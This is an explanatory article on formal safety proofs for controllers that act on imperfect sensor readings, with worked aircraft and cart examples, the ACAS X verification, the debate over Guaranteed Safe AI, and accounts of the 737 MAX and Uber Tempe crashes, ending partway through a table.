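# Safety proofs for cars, aircraft and robots that cannot see the world perfectly

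## What a safety proof of a controller says

In a cyber-physical system, software controls something physical, such as a car, an aircraft or a surgical robot. Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation coined the term around 2006, according to *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lee, 2015). Engineers divide such a system into a controller, which chooses the actions, and a plant, the physical part that those actions move. The controller is usually software, but it can be a person, such as a pilot flying by hand. One definition in *cyber physical systems*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, lists human components alongside digital and physical ones.

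A controller's mistake can kill people, so engineers want more assurance than test drives give. Each test drive or simulation covers only one course of events. A formal safety proof covers infinitely many by showing that no run of a mathematical model of the controller and the physical system it controls ever reaches a dangerous state. *Differential Dynamic Logic for Hybrid Systems*, a reference page on the logic behind these proofs, lists applications to the European Train Control System, the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X and mobile robots. In many such models, the controller acts on the true state of the world, such as the actual altitude, but a real controller has only sensor readings, which can be wrong.

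### Controller and plant as one program

The logic is differential dynamic logic (dL), which André Platzer introduced in 2007. A proof in dL starts from a hybrid program, a short program that describes both the controller's instantaneous decisions and the plant's motion over time, which follows differential equations. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) builds hybrid programs from six constructions.

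| Construction | Symbols | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | x := e | Set x to the value of e, instantly |
| Test | ?Q | Carry on if Q is true; otherwise discard this run |
| Differential equation | x′ = f(x) & Q | Let x change at the rate f(x), for any length of time during which Q stays true |
| Sequence | α; β | Run α, then β |
| Choice | α ∪ β | Run either α or β |
| Repetition | α* | Run α any number of times, including none |

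The motion may stop at any moment, not only at its time limit, so a property that holds after every run also holds at every instant during a run, including between control decisions.

The choice operator does not specify which of its two options runs, so a modeler can use it to represent unpredictable surroundings or to leave out details on purpose. In Platzer's example, the model of a car includes a choice between accelerating and braking but leaves out gears, engine speed and passenger comfort. A proof about that model has to hold for both options, so it covers any controller that keeps to them.

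The test needs the most care. It changes nothing if its condition is true and removes the run from consideration if the condition is false.

With these pieces, the usual safety claim has the form

pre → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe

Here ctrl is the program for one control decision and plant is the program for one stretch of motion. The square brackets mean "after every run of". The whole line means that if the condition pre is true at the start, the condition safe is true after any number of cycles of decision and motion, whatever the outcome of each choice.

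The reference page on dL gives the example of a train: v² ≤ 2b(m − z) → [train] z ≤ m. The train is at position z with speed v and braking power b, and m marks the end of the track that it currently has permission to use. The train needs a distance of v²/2b to stop, so the formula means that if the train can still stop by m, it never passes m. The formula doesn't require the train to arrive, so a train that stays in the station also satisfies it. To state that a system can reach its goal, dL has a separate operator, ⟨α⟩, which means "after at least one run of α".

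### An aircraft that stays above ground

*Dynamic Doxastic Differential Dynamic Logic for Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems* (Martins, Platzer and Leite, 2019) uses an aircraft model small enough to check by hand. In the model, alt is altitude in thousands of feet, yv is vertical velocity in thousands of feet per second, and t is a clock.

- pre and safe are the same condition: alt > 0
- ctrl: (?alt > 1; yv := −1) ∪ yv := 1
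- plant: t := 0; t′ = 1, alt′ = yv & t ≤ 1

The controller has two options. It may always climb at 1,000 feet per second. It may descend at the same rate only if the aircraft is above 1,000 feet. The aircraft then moves at the chosen velocity until the controller decides again, which happens after one second at the latest because the clock may not pass 1. (No airliner descends at anything like this speed. The figure keeps the arithmetic round.)

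The loop can repeat any number of times, so checking one cycle after another would never finish. The standard solution is to use an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every cycle preserves. The proof must show that the starting condition implies the invariant, that one cycle from any state satisfying the invariant leads only to states that also satisfy it, and that the invariant implies safety. For the aircraft, alt > 0 can serve as the invariant. The first and third steps are immediate because pre, safe and the invariant are all the same condition.

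The second step takes the most work. Suppose alt > 0 and the aircraft flies for s seconds, where s is between 0 and 1.

- If the controller chose to climb, the new altitude is alt + s, which is still above 0.
- If it chose to descend, the test had to succeed first, so alt was above 1. The new altitude is alt − s. Since s is at most 1, that is at least alt − 1, which is above 0.

Both options preserve the invariant, so the aircraft stays above ground for as long as the model runs. Martins and colleagues also prove a variant that replaces the one second with a symbol T, which stands for any positive length of time. A safe descent then requires alt > T, and a single proof covers every value of T.

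The invariant is this simple only because the model aircraft can reverse its vertical velocity instantly. A vehicle with inertia needs an invariant that relates position to speed, as the train's stopping condition does, and finding one is often the hard part. For models of realistic size, engineers use KeYmaera X, a program for building and checking dL proofs. It applies fixed rules to break the formula into smaller ones until only arithmetic remains, then passes that to existing solvers such as Mathematica or Z3. According to Platzer, the soundness of KeYmaera X's deductions depends on under 2,000 lines of its code. Researchers have also verified the logic's rules in two independent proof assistants, so errors of deduction are unlikely.

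Errors in the model are a more likely problem. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways in which a bad driving controller can be proved safe. In the first, the modeled surroundings adapt to the controller, so that a car that never brakes counts as safe because obstacles always move out of its way. In the second, the assumptions exclude every situation in which the controller would have had to act, so the proof establishes nothing about the controller.

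Deleting only the option to climb from the aircraft model produces something close to the second error. At or below 1,000 feet the test now fails and the controller has no alternative, so no run continues past that point. The aircraft is above ground in every remaining run, and the formula is still provable. But the controller can only descend, and at 800 feet it has no permitted action, although a real aircraft would keep moving.

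### The same controller with a wrong altimeter

In the next version, the controller can climb again and reads its altitude from an altimeter. The true altitude is 950 feet, but the altimeter shows 1,040. The software compares the reading, 1.04 thousand feet, with the threshold of 1. The test passes, and the controller selects descent. A full second later, the altitude is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, which puts the aircraft 50 feet below ground.

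The proof is correct. In the model, alt is the true altitude. At 0.95 the test ?alt > 1 fails, which excludes the descending run and leaves only the climb. The flight that ends in the ground is not a run of the model, so the proof's claim about "every run" does not cover it. Martins and colleagues point out that the descent condition in their own example tests the true altitude, while real pilots get the altitude from a noisy altimeter and act on what they believe.

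If the altimeter were perfect but the designer had typed the threshold as 0.9, the controller could again descend for a second from 950 feet and finish 50 feet underground. This time the proof attempt would fail at the second step, with that flight as a counterexample. The proof method detects the wrong threshold because the threshold is part of the model. The altimeter is not part of the model, so no altimeter error, however large, can make the proof fail.

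An altimeter that reads 90 feet too high is also harmless most of the time. At a true altitude of 5,000 feet, the descent is safe despite the error. The error matters only at true altitudes above 910 feet and up to 1,000, where the reading is over the threshold but the aircraft is not. A test program could easily miss such a narrow band. A full second's descent from within it ends less than 90 feet below ground, so the overshoot never exceeds the error. This suggests the repair that Martins and colleagues make in their second controller, which descends only if the pilot believes that the altitude would still be high enough after subtracting the largest possible altimeter error.

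### From the model to the real aircraft

An unqualified claim that a system is safe, stable or on time is really a claim about a model of the system. Lee calls this the "Kopetz principle", after the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, and quotes the mathematician Solomon Golomb on confusing the model with the system: "you will never strike oil by drilling through the map". Platzer makes the same point by noting that renaming the proved model of a bouncing ball from bouncing-ball.kyx to car.kyx and proving it again would not make any actual car safer.

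Maps are useful all the same, and so are proofs about models. What has to be added is a bridge to the real system. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, who surveyed 104 papers for the assumptions behind their guarantees, write the bridge as a formula:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". On the left, m is the model and x is anything else the designers fixed in advance, such as training data or calibration logs. On the right, w is the real system and e is the environment in which it operates. The letter u stands for all four together. Ĝ is the guarantee about the model, G is the guarantee about the real system, and A is the set of assumptions that connect them. So if the model has guarantee Ĝ and the assumptions in A hold, the real system has guarantee G, but without those assumptions the proof covers only the model.

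For the aircraft, Ĝ is the formula proved above, and G is the claim that this particular aircraft, on its actual flights, stays above ground. The assumptions include at least these:

- The vertical velocity switches at once to exactly 1,000 feet per second, up or down.
- The controller gets its turn at least once a second.
- The ground is at altitude zero everywhere.
- The number in the controller's test is the true altitude.

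The flight with the wrong altimeter breaks only the last of these assumptions. The aircraft can still fly safely with the same bad altimeter, for example at 5,000 feet, but the proof is no longer a reason to expect that it will.

The list is short because the model is tiny. In a larger system, the assumption that fails may be one that nobody wrote down. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, describes how the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated a large Soviet missile attack on October 5, 1960, because the rising moon was reflecting its radar signals. In Smith's account, the program worked correctly in terms of its model, but the model was too simple because its designers had not allowed for echoes from the moon. Smith sees no reason to believe that a formal proof of the program would have revealed the problem.

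Where the assumptions are explicit, engineers can at least measure how often they hold. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, did this for the component that steers a car along a planned route in Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. Ishii used KeYmaera X to prove properties of a simplified model of the component. The model has the same (ctrl; plant)* shape as the aircraft model. Ishii then recorded simulated drives on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, cut the recordings into short segments, and checked whether the actual software met the model's conditions in each one.

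With tolerances of 0.2 meters in position and 0.8 meters per second in speed, the car met every condition on about 84 percent of stretches in a simple simulator and about 77 percent in a more detailed one. It reached the target point on all of those stretches. The proof guarantees nothing for the others, though on roughly 1 percent of all stretches the car broke a condition on the way and still reached the target.

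The positions and speeds in this check came from the controller software. On a real road, they would be the car's own estimates, so a stretch could pass every check even if the car's estimated position was wrong.

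## Why these proofs usually take the true state as known

The people who write these proofs know that altimeters make errors. They leave the sensor out because the equations of motion are simpler without it, a different team usually handles it, and partial information can make a proof harder. These reasons partly justify omitting the sensor from a first model, but they are much weaker reasons for omitting it from the final safety argument for a real vehicle.

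### The equations are about true quantities

In the aircraft model, the equation alt′ = yv gives the rate at which the actual altitude changes, whatever the altimeter shows. Once alt is in the model, the shortest way to write the controller is to have it test alt directly. Modeling the altimeter reading requires a second variable, a rule for how much that variable may differ from alt, and a decision about how often the sensor updates it.

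Shared variable names make it easy to miss the assumption that the true state is known. In the aircraft's software, the variable "altitude" holds the latest sensor reading, but in the model it holds the true altitude. If a modeler copies the line "if altitude > 1000, descend" from the code into the proof, the condition then tests the true altitude instead of the reading.

Assuming perfect information is still useful for finding faults in the control logic. As long as the sensor can sometimes be exactly right, every run of the perfect-information model is also a run of the more realistic one. So any crash in the simple model is also a crash in the realistic one, and its cause is a fault in the control logic that a better sensor wouldn't fix. But a crash in the realistic model may not occur in the simple one, as the flight with the wrong altimeter showed. It makes sense to start with perfect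 information and add the sensor reading later, which for the small aircraft takes one extra variable and one extra assumption.

### Separate teams for estimation and control

On large projects, one team turns sensor data into an estimate of the state, and another designs a controller that treats the estimate as the true state. The separation principle, a theorem in control theory, supports this division of work for linear systems.

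A cart that has to stop at a mark on a track is enough to show how it works. Let x be the cart's distance from the mark in meters, and suppose the motor sets the speed u directly, so x′ = u. With the true position, the controller could use u = −kx, which slows the cart as it approaches. In practice it has an estimate x̂ and uses u = −kx̂. The estimator predicts the position from the commanded speed and corrects its prediction toward the sensor reading y at a rate l, so x̂′ = u + l(y − x̂). It corrects gradually because a sudden correction would pass every flicker of the sensor on to the motor. If the reading happens to be right (y = x), the estimation error e = x − x̂ and the position follow

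e′ = −le and x′ = −kx + ke

The equation for the error doesn't contain k, so the control team's choice of k doesn't affect the estimator's error. The error dies away, and after that the cart moves as if the controller saw the true position. Any positive k combined with any positive l brings the cart to the mark. The same argument works for linear systems with many variables, with matrices in place of k and l. A stronger version covers noise. If the noise follows Gaussian bell curves and the aim is to minimize an average of squared deviations, the best design connects the best estimator to the controller that would be best with perfect information.

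Suppose there is a wall 0.3 meters beyond the mark, k and l are both 1, and the cart starts 1 meter before the mark but is estimated to be 3 meters before it. If the controller used the true position, it would never take the cart past the mark. With the estimate, the position is x(t) = (1 − 2t)·exp(−t), so the cart passes the mark after half a second and hits the wall after about 0.85 seconds. Without the wall, the cart would overshoot by about 0.45 meters and then come back, as the theorem predicts. The theorem concerns only where the cart ends up, whereas a safety limit has to hold at every moment.

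The version with noise doesn't carry over to hard limits either. A controller can keep the average deviation small and still allow rare large ones, and a Gaussian error has no largest value, so no finite safety margin rules out every crash. The controller also needs to know how large the estimation error could be. If the estimated altitude is 1,040 feet, the model aircraft may descend for a second when the error is at most 10 feet, but not when it could be 90. So the estimation team has to provide an error bound with the estimate, and the control team has to use it.

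Teams can still divide the proof between them if they write down what each part assumes about the other. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a way to generate such assumptions automatically, by computing which sequences of outputs from a neural perception network would keep the whole system safe. The perception team then has a definite condition to meet, and engineers can check the same condition during operation.

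### What partial information costs a proof

A controller that sees the true state can choose its action from that state alone. With a partial view, it has to allow for every state that fits its readings so far. If a robot can be in 20 places, a planner that always knows the robot's location has 20 cases to consider, while one that doesn't may have to consider 1,048,575 sets of possible locations. John Reif showed in 1984 that this kind of growth is unavoidable in the worst case. In finite two-player games where one player can't see the whole position, deciding whether that player can force a win takes exponential time, compared with polynomial time when the player can see all of it.

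Planning is harder still when outcomes depend on chance. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed that such planning takes polynomial time when the planner sees the state. When the planner has only a partial view and the number of steps is fixed, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that without a limit on the number of steps the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can determine in every case whether some plan reaches its goal with more than a given probability.

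These results are about finding a controller. A dL proof usually starts from an existing controller, and checking that it copes with every reading inside an error bound is easier. The difficulty is mainly in the arithmetic. Proof tools for dL rely on quantifier elimination, which turns a statement about all values of a variable into an inequality without that variable. For example, "alt − s > 0 for every s from 0 to 1" becomes "alt > 1". In the worst case, the running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables, so each additional reading can make the proof take longer. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) used 18 variables in their proof about the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X, and they report that most of the effort went into simplifying arithmetic.

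The general problem is hard even with perfect information. Henzinger, Kopke, Puri and Varaiya showed in the 1990s that no algorithm can always decide whether a dangerous state is reachable, even for quite simple hybrid systems with no sensors in the model. Undecidability proofs of this kind typically encode a computer's unlimited memory in the exact digits of a real number, such as a position. A physical position can't store information that way, because the slightest disturbance changes the later digits.

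Martin Fränzle built on this observation in *Analysis of Hybrid Systems* (1999). His method for proving safety can fail only on systems whose safety depends on there being no noise at all, and an engineer would not want to certify such a system anyway.

*δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) makes a similar trade for formulas that can include functions such as sine and the exponential. The user chooses a small tolerance δ and writes a formula that describes a crash within a bounded range of values. The procedure reports either that the formula has no solution, which proves safety within that range, or that a version loosened by δ has one. The second answer can be a false alarm, but then some perturbation of size δ would make the design unsafe in the model.

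A little slack can thus make verification easier, but it does not replace a sensor model, because the tolerance loosens the numbers in the formula and does not describe what the controller sees. It also does not remove the exponential complexity of planning with a partial view. Still, the hardness results are a weak reason to leave a bounded error out of a proof about a controller that already exists.

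### What published guarantees state about sensing

Counting the assumptions in published papers can show how often researchers state the ones about sensing. Li and colleagues, whose formula for carrying a guarantee from a model to a real system appears above, collected 104 papers published from 2014 to 2024 and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from them. Of these papers, 43 were about verification, 36 about control, and 25 about runtime assurance, which means checks and recovery during operation.

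They used grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers build their categories from the material instead of fixing them beforehand. First, they marked passages that state a guarantee, the explicit or implicit assumptions behind it, and what happens if an assumption fails. They looked for phrases such as "provided that" and "subject to" as well as the word "assume". Next, they gave each passage one or more tags and revised the tag definitions until new papers fitted without changes. This produced 14 tags for assumptions and nine for guarantees. Finally, they grouped the assumption tags into four categories and coded 10 to 20 percent of the material twice to check consistency. They also tried to write each assumption as a formula and recorded which of 21 language features it needed, such as probabilities or conditions on time.

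Since one assumption can have several tags, the shares are out of 637 tags.

| Category | Share of tags | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Modeling | 53.8% | How the model simplifies the system, where it is valid, properties of neural networks |
| External constraints | 19.0% | Surroundings, people, faults, fixed tools such as simulators |
| Physical | 18.7% | Real dynamics, limits of motors and brakes, starting states, timing |
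| Interface and estimation | 8.5% | Sensing and perception |

Assumptions about sensing and perception together account for about 54 tags, and each makes up less than 6 percent. Assumptions about the initial state or operating range account for about 38 tags, or 6.0 percent. Safety is the most common guarantee, at 27 percent of guarantee tags, but perception assumptions make up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind feasibility or performance guarantees.

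Li and colleagues call sensing and perception "underspecified" rather than absent, and suggest that many analyses assume accurate sensing without stating it. Some papers do state their assumptions exactly. One example in the survey is a safety guarantee that holds only if at most k measurements go missing in any window of m. Many safety guarantees also hold only from a declared set of starting states, and a real controller has to use its sensors to find out whether it is in that set.

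The survey has limits that affect these numbers. It left out human interaction, real-time scheduling and security. The tags depend on human judgment, and the broad tag for abstraction may include assumptions that belong under sensing. The search terms probably favored modeling and verification over perception and case studies of deployed systems. Some authors may have cut their sensing assumptions to meet a page limit. The counts therefore describe what researchers write down, and engineers of deployed vehicles may handle imperfect sensing better or worse than the counts suggest.

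The team makes four recommendations to authors:

- **Initial conditions.** State whether the guarantee depends on the starting state. If it does, describe the shape and size of the permitted set and test how sensitive the result is to that size.
- **Sensing and perception.** State the conditions on the inputs, such as bounds on noise, delay and missing data, or a minimum detection rate for critical objects. Show how the result changes when these conditions become stricter or looser.
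- **Neural networks.** Report measurable properties, such as a limit on how fast the output can change with the input, and connect the guarantee to them.
- **Uncertainty.** Name the sources of randomness and keep chance in the collected data apart from chance in operation. A complete claim might be that, for at least 95 percent of the datasets the team could have collected, at least 99 percent of runs are safe.

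### A perfect-information proof for collision advice

The ACAS X proof is a good example of what a proof can achieve when its sensing assumption is explicit. ACAS X advises pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. It relies on a table of scores for each possible piece of advice, which the designers computed by optimizing against a probabilistic model of encounters. The table is too large for a direct proof, so Jeannin and colleagues identified a region of positions and speeds for each type of advice and proved that following the advice from within that region prevents a near collision, defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They then compared the table with those regions.

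The proof and the comparison rest on these assumptions:

- **Sensors.** The observer knows the exact positions and velocities of both aircraft. The authors call this an "omniscient observer" and say that it is unrealistic.
- **Intruder.** It keeps a constant vertical speed, and the horizontal velocity between the two aircraft doesn't change, so nobody turns.
- **Pilot.** The pilot starts to comply within a set delay and accelerates vertically at no less than a set rate. In the ACAS X specification, these are five seconds and a quarter of gravity for a first piece of advice.

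The actual system allows for uncertainty in its estimates of where the aircraft are, but the researchers assumed perfect knowledge to see how the table performs in the best case. They checked all 648 billion combinations of values stored in the table, which took about eight days on a 10-node computer cluster.

They counted a combination as a counterexample if the table's advice failed the proved condition while some other available advice met it. When they required advice to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever, they found around 15 billion counterexamples among about 196 billion combinations with no earlier advice in force. ACAS X could resolve many of these by changing its advice later, so they proved a second condition that allows for a correction. Between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples remained, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. Not all of them are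 dangerous, because the proved conditions guarantee safety but are stricter than necessary.

One fault occurs when an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute and an intruder 4,000 feet ahead and 600 feet higher is descending at 1,500 feet per minute. They close at 200 feet per second, so they meet horizontally after 20 seconds. If neither changes course, the first aircraft gains 660 feet and the intruder loses 500, so the first aircraft passes about 560 feet above the intruder. But the table advises the first aircraft not to climb. If its pilot levels off at once, with a downward acceleration of a quarter of gravity, the aircraft gains only about 70 feet and ends up roughly 30 feet below the intruder. Unless ACAS X changes its advice in time, following it causes a near collision that would not otherwise have happened. The ACAS X developers had independently found the same behavior in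 simulations and were already correcting it.

Better sensors would not remove this fault, since it occurs with perfect ones. The combinations that passed give less assurance, because the comparison did not cover errors in the estimated position or values between the stored points. If the estimated position is wrong, ACAS X looks up advice for a different encounter from the one the aircraft is in. Jeannin and colleagues list sensor uncertainty as future work, along with curved flight and intruders that accelerate vertically.

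Evidence from software suggests that failures after a proof tend to occur at such boundaries. Fonseca and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, reviewed and tested three systems that coordinate several computers over a network and had published machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the operating system, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the proved protocols themselves. Three research systems are a small sample, and none controlled a vehicle. Still, a sensor connects a proved controller to its surroundings much as that unverified code connects a proved protocol to the network.

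### The dispute over proofs about AI in the physical world

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof from single controllers to powerful AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an architecture with three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee can be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound that improves with more computing.

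Their case starts from the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its precautions within a day. A good test record is also reliable only while conditions stay the same, and human drivers may become more aggressive around automated cars as they get used to them. The proposal defines the world model as one that must cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much. A model that leaves out sensor error does not meet this definition wherever the error could cause harm.

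Andrew Dickson objects that nobody can build such models for the threats that matter most. Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, while claims about physical systems remain estimates. Predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level and measuring its starting condition in impossible detail. Zac Hatfield-Dodds agrees about the biology, saying in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the modeling would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

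Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees even if nobody knows the exact temperature. Such a model, called a sound over-approximation, includes everything that can really happen and perhaps much that can't. It doesn't need complete initial conditions. For the virus, Ammann suggests checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This avoids simulating the body but would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann says the approach suits areas with solid science behind them, such as electrical grids, but is not promising for chatbots.

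Hatfield-Dodds answered in the comments that it is "risible" to expect over-approximations that are both sound and tight enough to be useful, and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter asked how anyone would over-approximate human psychology. Steve Omohundro, also a co-author of the proposal, defended a more limited version for DNA synthesis machines. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes no others. That is far easier to prove, but the board would have to judge which sequences are safe.

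The main question is whether a model can include every dangerous possibility and still permit useful action. For the small aircraft, assuming that the altimeter is off by at most 90 feet gives a usable controller. A bound of 10,000 feet would be easier to defend but would rule out almost every descent. Ammann's reply is convincing for quantities that engineers can measure and bound, but much less so for people's behavior, for which nobody has yet offered a comparable bound. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents should learn their world models from experience and measure how far a simplified version departs from what they learned. This could reduce the work of modeling, but the measured error is only as reliable as the experience the agent learned from.

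The largest practical test of the idea, the £59 million Safeguarded AI program funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has since moved away from physical systems. In a November 2025 interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, David Dalrymple, then the program's director, said that it would extend its tools beyond the control of cyber-physical systems to areas such as software and hardware verification. ARIA later dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications in favor of cybersecurity, according to the program's page, *Safeguarded AI*. The stated reason was the speed of AI progress, so the change doesn't show that the physical models had failed. Existing projects continued, but the critics will have fewer demonstrations from this program to judge.

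Dalrymple said in the ARIA interview that AI may let engineers produce formally verified software faster and more cheaply. That would not show whether a model of the world is accurate, because a prover can check all of a program's code but can't determine from it how far an altimeter may err. Ammann, who now directs the ARIA program, similarly argues in its May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that as proving scales up, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people need to audit carefully.

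## How wrong readings have led automatic controllers into unsafe actions

Proving that the small aircraft's 1,000-foot rule for descending is safe with a real altimeter first requires a list of the ways the altimeter can be wrong. Cars have longer lists because they use cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light).

### What a controller can be wrong about

- Random noise: at a true altitude of 980 feet, the altimeter shows 965, then 990, then 1,005, and the third reading permits a descent that ends 20 feet underground.
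- Constant bias: an altimeter set for the wrong air pressure always reads 90 feet too high, and averaging a thousand readings leaves the error at 90 feet.
- Slow drift: an error that grows by 10 feet an hour stays within a 90-foot bound for nine hours and then exceeds it.
- Stuck or failed sensor: the altimeter freezes at 1,500 feet, so after a one-second descent to 500 feet it still permits another.
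- Delay: during a descent, a reading that is half a second old is 500 feet too high.
- Blind area: a radar with a 20-degree field of view covers a strip only 3.5 meters wide at a distance of 10 meters, so it misses a child standing 3 meters to one side.
- Misclassification: if software labels a pedestrian walking at 1.4 meters per second as a fixed object, its prediction is 4.2 meters off after three seconds, even if the measured position was exact.
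- Sensors that fail together: two altimeters that each fail on one flight in 1,000 will both fail on one flight in a million if the failures are independent, but on about one in 10,000 if a tenth of the failures come from ice that blocks both.

A single error bound can cover bias, as well as noise that has a maximum size. It can cover drift if mechanics recalibrate the sensor often enough, and delay if the bound is at least the top speed multiplied by the longest delay. It can't cover a frozen altimeter, which can be wrong by any amount, a blind area, which produces no reading to bound, or a wrong label, which isn't a number. Martins and colleagues state the error bound in their aircraft example only for an altimeter that is "operating properly", so it doesn't cover a broken one.

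Whether a sensor error is dangerous depends on the controller and the situation. In *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections*, Yang and Ozay (2021) model the controller's reading as y = g(x, v), where x is the true state and v is the sensor's error. Their algorithm searches for a starting state, a series of outside disturbances and a series of sensor errors that together lead to an unsafe state. It excludes starting states from which the disturbances alone could force any controller to fail, so in every case it finds, a controller with perfect information could have stayed safe.

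They also give a small example in which two states can produce the same reading but need opposite actions. A controller that uses only the latest reading must fail in one of them. If the system started in some other state, a controller that remembers earlier readings can tell the two apart. The test car in Tempe, described below, repeatedly discarded that kind of memory.

### The angle-of-attack sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

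Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed after their software acted directly on false sensor data. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. Martins and colleagues attribute 574 deaths in three accidents to pilots' false beliefs after sensor failures. That total matches the combined deaths in these two crashes and the crash of Air France flight 447.

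The software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), used the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle was high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but MCAS read only one of them on each flight.

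According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash, mechanics had replaced the left sensor the day before. The replacement was misaligned and read about 21 degrees too high, so at one point in the flight it showed 18 degrees while the right sensor showed −3. MCAS was using the left sensor because it was the aircraft's first flight of the day.

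MCAS therefore pushed the nose down on an aircraft that was nowhere near a stall. Each activation could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. When a pilot corrected with the electric trim switches, MCAS reset and could act again five seconds later. KNKT's timeline lists 21 activations in a little over five minutes, and the captain countered them well enough to hold altitude. After he handed over control, the first officer's corrections were too short. The stabilizer moved further toward nose-down with almost every cycle, until a 103-pound pull on the control column could no longer hold the aircraft up.

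The same bias also caused errors in the speed and altitude readings, because the aircraft's computers use the angle of attack to correct them. Shortly after takeoff, the captain's altimeter showed 340 feet and the first officer's showed 570. One bad sensor thus produced errors in three quantities, and a safety analysis that treated those errors as independent would have greatly underestimated the chance of them occurring together.

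Before the aircraft entered service, Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest of four severity levels. That level didn't require a fault tree analysis, in which engineers work backward from a dangerous event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, but only by 0.6 degrees. They did not include a false angle-of-attack reading, so the test pilots did not face the stall warning and conflicting instruments that a false reading would also cause. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would correct each one fully.

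The sensors rarely failed. Boeing reported 25 stall warnings during or shortly after takeoff, mostly from angle-of-attack failures, in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours on 737s, or about one per 10 million hours. KNKT argues that the failure should have been rated "hazardous", one level more severe than it was rated. That level requires a probability below one in 10 million per flight hour, which in practice usually means using two sensors. The reported rate was therefore only borderline for a design with one sensor.

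On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor went wrong shortly after takeoff, reaching 74.5 degrees while the right one never showed more than 15.3. The French accident investigation bureau (BEA) gives these figures in *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, which includes a summary of the Ethiopian report. The bureau says that something, most likely a bird, had struck the left sensor and broken off its vane.

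On that flight, the autopilot acted on the false angle before MCAS did. The captain had switched on the autopilot, and the false angle had raised the calculated minimum safe speed above 340 knots, the aircraft's maximum operating speed. The autopilot lowered the nose to reach that minimum, and the aircraft descended at 1,400 feet per minute. The autopilot disconnected about half a minute after engaging.

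Once the flaps were up, MCAS commanded nose-down trim four times, although the third command had no effect because the crew had switched off the electric trim. After the fourth, the aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the Ethiopian investigators, who gave the probable cause as repeated MCAS commands "due to erroneous AOA [angle of attack] input". The BEA agrees about the role of MCAS but argues that the crew's actions also contributed.

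Both errors were far larger than any bound that would suit a working sensor. A bound of 21 degrees would cover the Lion Air sensor, but MCAS would then hardly ever act in a real approach to a stall, because it would have to ignore any high reading that a 21-degree error could explain.

### Changing labels in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found no reported sensor failure. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software tracked her until the crash but never labeled her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

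The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. An object labeled "other" counted as standing still. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
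| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
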